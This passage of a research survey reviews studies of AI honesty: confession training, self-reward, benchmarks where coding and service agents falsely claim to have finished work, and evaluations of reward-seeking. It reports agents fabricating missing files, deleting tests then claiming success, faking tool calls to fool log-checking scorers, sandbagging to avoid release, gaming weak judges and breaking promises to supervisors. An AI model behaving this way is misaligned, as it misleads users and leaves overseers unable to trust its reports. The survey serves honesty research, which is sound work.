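Caution doesn't always lower the success rate. In Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board, GracefulRL with c = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to stay safe reaches positions where winning is easier. With the same c, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that never won and never hit a mine.

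The experiments did not cover coding agents or other long tasks, where the fallback would itself need checking. If an agent could earn credit just by saying it had restored a database, training would reward the claim whether or not it was true.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, another message asks it for a confession. The confession must list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

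The score trains only the confession, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep its reward for passing and get more reward for admitting that it cheated. If the admission cancelled the first reward, denying the cheating would bring a higher reward on average whenever the denial had any chance of fooling the judge.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from its training tasks. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just those with violations. If the model had broken instructions in 30% of its responses, for example, it would have hidden or overlooked about one violation in seven.

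The most informative experiment used a judge that was easy to fool. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its scores from the weak judge rose, while a stronger evaluator found that its answers were getting worse. The weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

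Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain honest confessions by arguing that telling the truth is easier than lying. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating gets more reward on average. Denying the cheat might also fool the confession judge half the time, but an honest admission only has to show how the cheat worked. If the judge can verify that more than half the time, admitting the cheat gets more reward on average than denying it.

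The argument is strongest when the model can point to something specific it did. It is weaker when the model falsely reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge would have to search the whole answer for faults, which can be as hard as the original task. A model could also admit a minor fault and leave out a serious one. The word-count experiment doesn't test these cases, because each violation was easy to check once the model had pointed it out.

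OpenAI found that almost all of the missed violations came from real confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The agent that claimed to have reviewed 40 files after opening 25 could check its own log, so a confession might well correct the claim. A confession would be less likely to catch its misreading of the refund code, because the agent would probably misread it again.

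Barak and colleagues ran further tests with an improved version of the training. After misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to admit a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After training, it appeared to confess less often. In most of these cases, it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. The researchers also note that a confession may cover only what someone thought to ask about.

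Confessions don't correct the answer. A user who reads only the letter with the false word counts is still misled, and training on the task reward still reinforces the false counts.

### Consistent self-assessment without an answer key

The methods described so far use an outside check or a separate judge. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) instead try to teach a model its own limits by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then assesses each one eight times. The reward is the share of assessments that agree with the majority. If the model judges a task feasible six times out of eight, for example, the reward is 0.75. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum reward.

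The reward also favours inventing tasks that are easy to classify. Kale and Dhami noticed their models drifting towards overly simple or complex tasks and towards wording that produced agreement. They added filters to remove near-duplicates, unnatural text and giveaways such as requests for images.

Another problem is that the published settings list a sampling temperature of 0 for the self-assessments. At that temperature, a model always picks its most probable next token, so all eight assessments should be nearly identical. The reward would then be close to 1 for almost every task and would provide little training signal.

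Over 30 rounds, consistency between the tasks a model proposed and its later assessments of them rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for a Llama model and from 39.2% to 48.3% for a Qwen model. (The reported 28% improvement for Llama is relative; the rise is about nine percentage points.) This test measures much the same thing as the reward, so it can't show that the assessments became more accurate.

The only outside evidence comes from SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Kale and Dhami used 500 of each and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions flagged as unanswerable that are) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags). Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%.

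If F1 has its usual meaning here, a model that flagged all 1,000 questions would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. That F1 is higher than the trained Llama model's and almost as high as the trained Qwen model's. Training could therefore have raised F1 by making the models flag more questions, without making them better at telling the two kinds apart. Separate figures for precision and recall would help settle this, as would a run with random rewards, which alone have raised some models' mathematics scores.

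SelfAware also tests whether a model can tell which questions are answerable, which is different from knowing which ones it can answer itself. A question such as "What is 17 × 24?" is answerable even if the model would get it wrong. One task that Qwen classed as infeasible was to write a program that extracts social security numbers and card details from customer emails. A model might well refuse to do this even if it were able to. To test self-knowledge directly, researchers could have the model predict which tasks it can do, let it attempt all of them, and mark the results with an answer key.

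### What needs ground truth, and how far honesty carries over

A model might learn honesty on tasks with known answers and apply it elsewhere. The strongest evidence comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and, when asked whether it was true, said it was not. In the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it.

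The researchers then gave the model long agent tasks with a secret second goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having a hidden goal when questioned. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, with an F1 of 0.98, and made false confessions at most 1% of the time. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. It was just as willing to pursue the goal as it had been before fine-tuning.

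| Method | Ground truth used in training | Result beyond the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward with confidence penalty | An answer key for every question | Calibration error of 0.21 on six other datasets, against 0.46 after training on correctness alone |
| GracefulRL | An outside check of every attempt | F1 of 0.68 for declining unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine |
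| Confessions | None; a model judges each report | Unconfessed violations in 4.4% of cases |
| Fine-tuning on admitted errors | Known answers to 385 questions | F1 of 0.98 for admitting hidden goals |
| KnowRL | None for the reward; people checked 100 example tasks | F1 of 0.63 to 0.68 on SelfAware |

The results in the right-hand column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that honest reporting can carry over to new tasks, but unevenly. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had a calibration error seven times as large on unfamiliar datasets as on its training task, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. On the unanswerable questions, the most cautious setting of GracefulRL did better than a standard instruction-trained Qwen model of the same size, which had an F1 of 0.59.

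Each of these tests also had known answers, which the researchers needed for scoring. The claim that a model would report honestly on work nobody can check is therefore an extrapolation. That extrapolation is more plausible for simple facts about the model's own conduct, such as which instructions it received, than for the quality of an argument or a forecast.

In the hidden-goal experiment, Li and colleagues found that open-ended questions led to more denials than multiple-choice ones, and that asking whether the model had done harm worked less well than asking about a hidden goal. They questioned the model only after it had finished each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would volunteer a failure in an ordinary final message to a user.

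## False claims of completion by released agents

When a coding agent finishes a job, the user usually reads its final message rather than the long log of what it did. Several studies from 2026 compare these messages with the log or with the final state of a database the agent worked on. The main rates they report range from about 80% to well under 1%, largely because the studies count different things and divide by different totals.

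### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs, to test whether agents accurately report how much they read. The jobs are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), a release check of a payments service (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan based on a software team's backlog (519 files). For each job, the agent writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped its review. Each proprietary model's context window can hold all the files for any one job.

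The study tested eight proprietary models, each in its developer's own command-line tool, and four open-weight models in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

A program checked the record of tool calls. It counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appears in no other file. For reviews that left files untouched, a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided what the agent had told the user:

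| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs. Only the last, falsely claiming a full review, is an overclaim, and separating the two changes how the models compare. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 41%.

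Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. A report can also omit important facts even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

The file check is lenient because it counts a file as read if the agent read even one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. If such an agent says it read everything in full, the benchmark doesn't count that as an overclaim.

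However, Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough review, after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Asking the agent to explain its scope also encourages a statement about coverage that an ordinary report might not contain. The 80.4% therefore applies only to long, tedious reviews that the agent did not finish.

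To check the judge, the researchers had it assess each incomplete review eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the reviews. As with majority voting, this agreement shows consistency but doesn't establish accuracy. But the judge had an easier task than most judges do, because it was told which files the agent had left unread and only had to interpret the report.

### Missed defects and subagents

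Each job contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

Whether an agent reports a defect depends on whether it read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others. The false claim doesn't explain why agents miss defects, but it harms the user afterwards, because a user who believes the agent read everything has no reason to check the 113 proofs it didn't read.

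An agent can also read a file and misreport its contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step had a justification, when only the faulty step lacked one. The file check would count these runs as complete.

In a further experiment with six models, the researchers required subagents (helper agents that do part of the work) in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

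Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. However, the chance of getting a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31% with subagents because more of the reviews were complete, and that figure is more useful to someone who delegates a review. The remaining false claims may also have a different source, since a main agent that sees only its subagents' summaries can repeat a false claim that nothing in its own context contradicts. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

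### False success in customer service

OverclaimBench compares an agent's report with its actions, while *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares the report with the result. The paper's main data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and a program then checks whether the final state is correct. Eight models produced 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 failed this check.

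Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for specific phrases. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as false successes. Those with phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

| Type of service | Conversations | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all conversations |
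|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

(Advani's text gives 48% for retail in one place.)

Advani attributes the low telecom figure to the customer's ability to check the agent's claims. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and if it says that a refund has gone through, the simulated customer cannot check. In the telecom tasks, which involve troubleshooting, the customer can see whether the problem is still there and can challenge a premature claim of success before the conversation ends.

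This is plausible, but it rests on one type of service with only 15 false successes, and Advani presents it as a hypothesis. Different wording can't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the rate in the other two domains. Transfers to human staff could explain more of it, because they count as honest failures. A service whose agents transfer customers more often would have a lower rate even if the customer couldn't check anything.

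This study can count a conversation as a false success even if the agent did not overclaim in Smyth and colleagues' sense, because the check fails if the final state is wrong in any respect. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong booking and writes "your booking has been cancelled" has accurately described its action, but its conversation counts as a false success. The figures therefore combine invented actions with ordinary mistakes that the agent reported confidently. They range from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

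To avoid relying on phrases, Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a set of tasks in email, payment, music and other apps. At the end of each task, the agent can record its status as "success" or "fail", and separate tests check the result. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. This excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much older than those in OverclaimBench.

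### Why model judges missed false successes

A developer without access to the correct final state might ask another model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this on tau2-bench with five judges and several prompts, and the best result was an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

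The judges seem to have trusted the agent's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave messages that admitted failure a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on average, than messages that claimed success. Some of those claims were true, but even among failed tasks, the judges gave higher failure scores when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 when it could see the closing message and 0.64 when the message was hidden. Giving that judge the full task specification resulted in a score of 0.63, so missing information about the task was not the main problem. To catch a false success, a judge must work out what the records should look like and compare that with every change the agent made, which is much harder than accepting a fluent statement that the refund is on its way.

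The AppWorld test can't support Advani's argument that judges failed there too. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, but all 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report. The best AUROC was 0.54, but a perfect judge would have answered "no" with equal confidence every time and scored 0.5.

A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples to recognise typical words and phrases, did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. But it depended heavily on each service's vocabulary, and its AUROC fell to 0.70 or less when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or vice versa.

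Advani also reports that, when each could flag 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but about 45% of the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's set can catch at most 22% of its false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on how common false successes are, so the classifier's advantage is real but smaller than these percentages suggest. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

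### When the task cannot be done

Unlike OverclaimBench, where agents could have finished their work, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put an obstacle in the way of each of 200 tasks and tested whether 11 models would report it. An agent might have to answer questions about a file that its reading tool can't open, or download a document that doesn't exist. A model judge compared each agent's final answer with what had happened.

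When the reading tool was broken, the agents answered without reporting the failure 62.5% of the time on average. When the file opened but lacked the needed information, they did so 76.4% of the time. In tasks where the intended file was unreadable but a similar one was nearby, they used the substitute without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they fabricated a file and treated it as the original in 45.0% of cases.

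A model's rate could vary widely with the type of obstacle. GPT-5 never fabricated the nonexistent document, but it failed to report the broken reading tool 62.5% of the time. Each rate comes from only about 40 tasks per model.

Instructions and tools also made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues told three models to be honest about such failures, unreported failures fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. In another test, giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but cut undisclosed use of the substitute file only from 52.5% to 45.0%. Requiring a fixed answer format raised one DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failures from 47.5% to 87.5%. An agent may be less likely to mention that it couldn't open a file when the format has no place to say so.

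Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception because the logs often show that the agent had noticed the obstacle before it substituted or invented something. This is better evidence that the agent knew its report was misleading than the report alone, though it doesn't establish that the agent meant to mislead. The rates apply only to tasks with an obstacle, and the study doesn't measure how often users run into one.

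### Real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and a team at the research organisation Transluce studied ordinary use of coding agents. They used a model to read and judge coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own staff. Their term "overselling" covered false, misleading or overconfident statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

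The judge flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions, or about 86, and in 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code directly to users. The figures exclude milder overselling. The team wrote the judge's instructions to avoid wrongly labelling cases as severe, which makes it more likely that some severe cases were missed.

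The rate in the public collection was many times the rate at Transluce, but the two collections differ in their users, tasks and models, so the data can't show why. Zhang also warns against using the results to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

Another study of real use, by Tang and colleagues, uses a different denominator. The study, which Smyth and colleagues cite, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This figure therefore doesn't measure how often inaccurate self-reports occur across all sessions.

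*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR mainly asked whether such agents could begin operating without human knowledge. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to do so on a small scale. Smyth and colleagues cite the risk report's findings that agents cheated more on the hardest tasks and, in some documented cases, invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. These cases show that the problem occurs in the developers' own work, but not how often.

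Most of these studies rely on the agent's log to establish what happened, which works only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite a later METR investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

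Anthropic publishes honesty test results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that in one of these tests Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is consistent with those figures, although its text gives no exact rates. It reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than all the other models tested, and that earlier models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time.

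The test's design makes its percentages hard to apply to other settings. Anthropic showed each model a finished coding transcript with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary of the work. A summary counted as dishonest if it did not volunteer the failures, so the rate includes omissions as well as false statements. The transcripts came from earlier training runs, and Anthropic chose ones in which the original model had misled the user. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 65.2% therefore doesn't measure how often it misreports its ordinary work.

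The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. If the transcripts came from models similar to Sonnet 4.6, they would be unusually likely to expose that model's weaknesses. Anthropic notes this effect in a related test, where a model without tools is asked to run code or read a file. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time and Opus 4.8 95% of the time, but Anthropic built the test from cases where Opus 4.6 had failed, which lowered Opus 4.6's score.

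Fable 5 did far worse on OverclaimBench, where it falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs, or 73.6% of the runs in which the review was incomplete. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. In the summary test, the failures are visible in a short transcript and the user asks about the state of the work. In a file review, nothing shows the agent that 59 files are still unopened, so it has to keep track of them itself through a much longer job.

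Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, does not list the summary test among its honesty evaluations. It includes a broader audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which a judge model scored "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 scored better than earlier models. The result is an average score, not a percentage of sessions, and Anthropic says such scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

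A different test in the same card gave a less favourable result. Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the model's working files, for example in an old version of the code, and checked whether the model would disclose using it. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The resulting code may work, so this is not a false success, but a user who reads the report would be misled about how the model got the solution.

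The studies of finished agents described above did not examine training, so they cannot show how the agents came to make false claims. The September card is a partial exception, because Anthropic also ran a classifier over episodes from reinforcement learning. The classifier flagged an episode only if the model's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On training tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared.

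These figures show that clear-cut false reports occurred during training and were less common in newer models, but not whether training encouraged them. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare the rewards for false and honest reports on similar work, or train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

### How rates near 80% and near 2% can both be right

The rates differ mainly in which cases they include and how serious a false statement must be to count:

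| Measurement | Cases included | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | 774 incomplete reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about the gap | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench | All 1,140 reviews | A false claim of full coverage | 35.9% |
| Retail service | 895 failed conversations | A closing message that claims success | 47% |
| Retail service | All 4,029 conversations | A closing message that claims success | about 10% |
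| Public coding sessions | All 4,788 sessions | Flagrant or consequential overselling | 1.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 in training | Episodes on shared training tasks | A clear contradiction between report and actions | 0.18% |

The first and fifth rows could describe the same agent. Suppose 1,000 users each give an agent a job. It finishes 900 jobs and leaves 100 partly undone, and 80 of its 100 reports on the unfinished jobs are misleading. It then misleads users on 80% of unfinished jobs but 8% of all jobs. If 20 of the misleading reports are flagrant or have serious consequences, severe cases occur in 2% of all jobs.

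The real proportions are unknown and depend on how often users assign work that the agent doesn't finish. The OverclaimBench figures are more relevant to someone who has just received a report on a long and tedious review, since most of the reviews in that benchmark were incomplete. The 1.8% figure is a better guide to how often a typical coding session involves a serious false claim of completion, though it leaves out milder cases.

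## Whether self-reward causes the false claims

Self-reward can inflate a model's grades in the laboratory, and released agents sometimes claim to have finished work they left undone. To conclude that the first causes the second, one has to accept four premises:

1. Developers train agents on rewards that a model's judgment decides.
2. The judges accept some false claims of success.
3. Training makes whatever the judges accept more common.
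4. The habit carries over from training to ordinary use.

These premises would support the same conclusion about any lenient judge. Self-reward in particular can be the cause only if the lenient judge is the model in training or a close copy of it.

### What developers disclose about their judges

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early use of AI feedback. Anthropic trained a separate preference model on a model's choices between answers, and used that preference model to supply the reward. The model being trained therefore never set its reward directly by rating its own current work.

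According to a 2025 technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, its model Kimi K2 compared its own responses using written criteria on tasks with no checkable answer, and these comparisons set the reward. Moonshot kept updating the model's judging with results from tasks that a program could check, so the judging was partly based on external evidence. The criteria penalised hedging and disclaimers, and Moonshot acknowledged that this could favour answers that sound confident.

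Reflection AI's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the rewards used to train Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, on different kinds of work. Solutions to competitive programming problems had to pass every test, and answers to search questions had to match a reference answer. For reports, spreadsheets and presentations, a judge with tools opened the finished files, checked calculations and sources, and scored each item on a list of criteria. Work that scored above a threshold earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0.

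The description of this judge doesn't name the model behind it or say whether it was related to Beam. Reflection did worry about relatedness at an earlier stage, when models wrote new office tasks. The models that wrote and checked the tasks came from the same family, so the company added a filter from another family. This filter protected the quality of the tasks but not the reward, and it kept only about 42% of the tasks.

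Model judges are now routine in post-training, which a December lecture by Lambert (2026), *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes as many rounds in which a reward model or a language-model judge scores new responses. The first premise is therefore well supported if it covers any model judge. If it covers only self-judging, the clear cases are Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2, whose self-grades were checked by a separate verifier. None of these documents identifies the judges used to train the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok agents in the studies of overclaiming.

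The missing detail matters because a judge's errors depend on how it is related to the policy. A judge that shares the policy's changing parameters can grow more lenient during training. A frozen copy of the policy can't, but it starts with the same blind spots. An unrelated model has its own blind spots, although Zhou's experiments showed that blind spots overlap between models.

### Whether the judges accept false claims

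Judges have given full marks to answers that only claimed to meet the criteria, and they have been poor at detecting agents' false claims of success. But those judges mostly read text, and a developer's judge may have better tools, so attempts to train useful models provide more informative evidence.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They tried a reward based on how concerning the findings were, then a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to overclaim in the full sense, manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions that it hadn't established.

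The same project also shows how to avoid the problem. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang also included targets with nothing to find, where the auditor should report finding nothing. When these targets made up half of the batch, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100, and its investigations became better than those of the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

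Before training on its office tasks, Reflection tested them for loopholes by having models try to earn marks without doing the work, and gave some of them the scoring criteria. One judge then checked the resulting files against the criteria, while another checked whether they achieved the purpose of the task. Where the two disagreed, the task was probably exploitable. During training, an "integrity judge" examined both the finished work and the steps behind it, and gave zero reward for shortcuts such as unsupported sources. This check could catch an agent that claims to have read a document it never opened. Reflection doesn't report how many shortcuts the judge missed, so it isn't clear how many such claims still earned reward.

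The second premise is true of some judges, then, but a developer can do a lot to make it less true.

### Whether training spreads what the judges accept

This is the best-supported premise. In a small simulation, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a hidden quality and varied only its correlation with an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

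Reflection AI applied similar reasoning to its own training runs. Let π be the share of rollouts that show some behaviour, and let g be its advantage, meaning how far its average reward lies above that of the alternatives, in units of the rewards' spread. The log-odds L of the behaviour then change at a rate of about

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that describes how fast the recipe learns. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative and stays where it is if g is zero.

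Suppose a model attempts a job 16 times and never finishes it. In eight attempts it claims to have finished, and the judge passes six of them. In the other eight it admits the job is unfinished, and the judge passes two. The average reward is 0.75 for false claims and 0.25 for honest reports. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of all 16 rewards, which is 0.5, gives false claims an average advantage of 1 over honest reports, so training will make false claims more common. An accurate check of the job would fail all 16 attempts, so training would favor neither kind of report.

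Rare behaviours spread slowly because of the factor π(1 − π). It is 0.25 when half the rollouts contain a false claim and about 0.02 when 2% do, so the log-odds rise about 13 times more slowly at 2%.

Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used measurements from the start of training to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same method predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, but Reflection's examples are template-heavy answers and needless formatting, not false claims of completion.

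Reflection's work on factual questions is more relevant to overclaiming. An early reward distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection replaced that reward with a simpler one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it had declined at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. Training that selects for rewarded answers can therefore reduce false confidence as well as spread it, if the judge has the correct answers.

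There is also a little direct evidence about self-reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small Qwen model rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the answer's reward. The rating text earned nothing extra for a high number, so the model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote in the answer. Across 60 runs, the resulting behaviors ranged from claiming human-like feelings to writing strings of hyphenated words. One model learned to announce "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

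That is a false report of success in text that a user would read, and the model's own verdict rewarded it. But Zhong calls the work a toy project, and most of the prompts asked the model about itself or posed moral dilemmas, so it had little work to report on. The variety of outcomes also suggests that praising its own answer is only one of many ways a model can earn a high reward from itself.

### Greenblatt's case against poor grading

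In April 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a broader version of the causal argument in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The piece draws mostly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often ran unsupervised on large jobs that were hard to check. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of such jobs undone and said it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially those that a program couldn't easily test. At one point Greenblatt set up a script that let the agent exit only after declaring that it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes lied about having done so.

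Greenblatt thinks the main cause of the false claims is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader notices a botched section more readily than a missing one, a model scores higher by leaving the section out without saying so than by trying and failing. He calls the resulting behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it more to a mix of habits and motivated reasoning than to a deliberate plan to deceive.

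He acknowledges that he chose tasks that bring the problem out, and that he doesn't know how much of it would remain if developers fixed the incentives in their current training tasks. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work that is comparably hard for the models of that time, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

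His hypothesis concerns bad grading in general. The bad grading could come from a model judging itself, a hurried person, or an incomplete set of tests, so confirming the hypothesis would not show that self-reward causes the false claims.

Readers who shared his experience disagreed about how to explain it. One critic argued that the behaviours look like reflexes, because they persist after the user says they are unwelcome, whereas an agent that wanted to please the user would stop. Another replied that experiments had shown models adapting to what they believe a grader wants. Another comment suggested that honest incompetence may be the greater danger, since nobody has a reason to check work that looks right to both the model and its user.

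### Whether the habit carries over

The dispute over reflexes bears on the fourth premise. A reflex learned under a lenient judge should appear in ordinary use whether or not anyone is checking, while a model that thinks about its grader might overclaim only where it expects not to be caught. Meinke (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that declines to cheat because a grader might notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

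Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a coding job that it couldn't finish without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

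| Version of o3 | Grader thought to reward completion | Grader thought to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before this fine-tuning, so the belief that changed its behavior was that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because they all made promises more salient.

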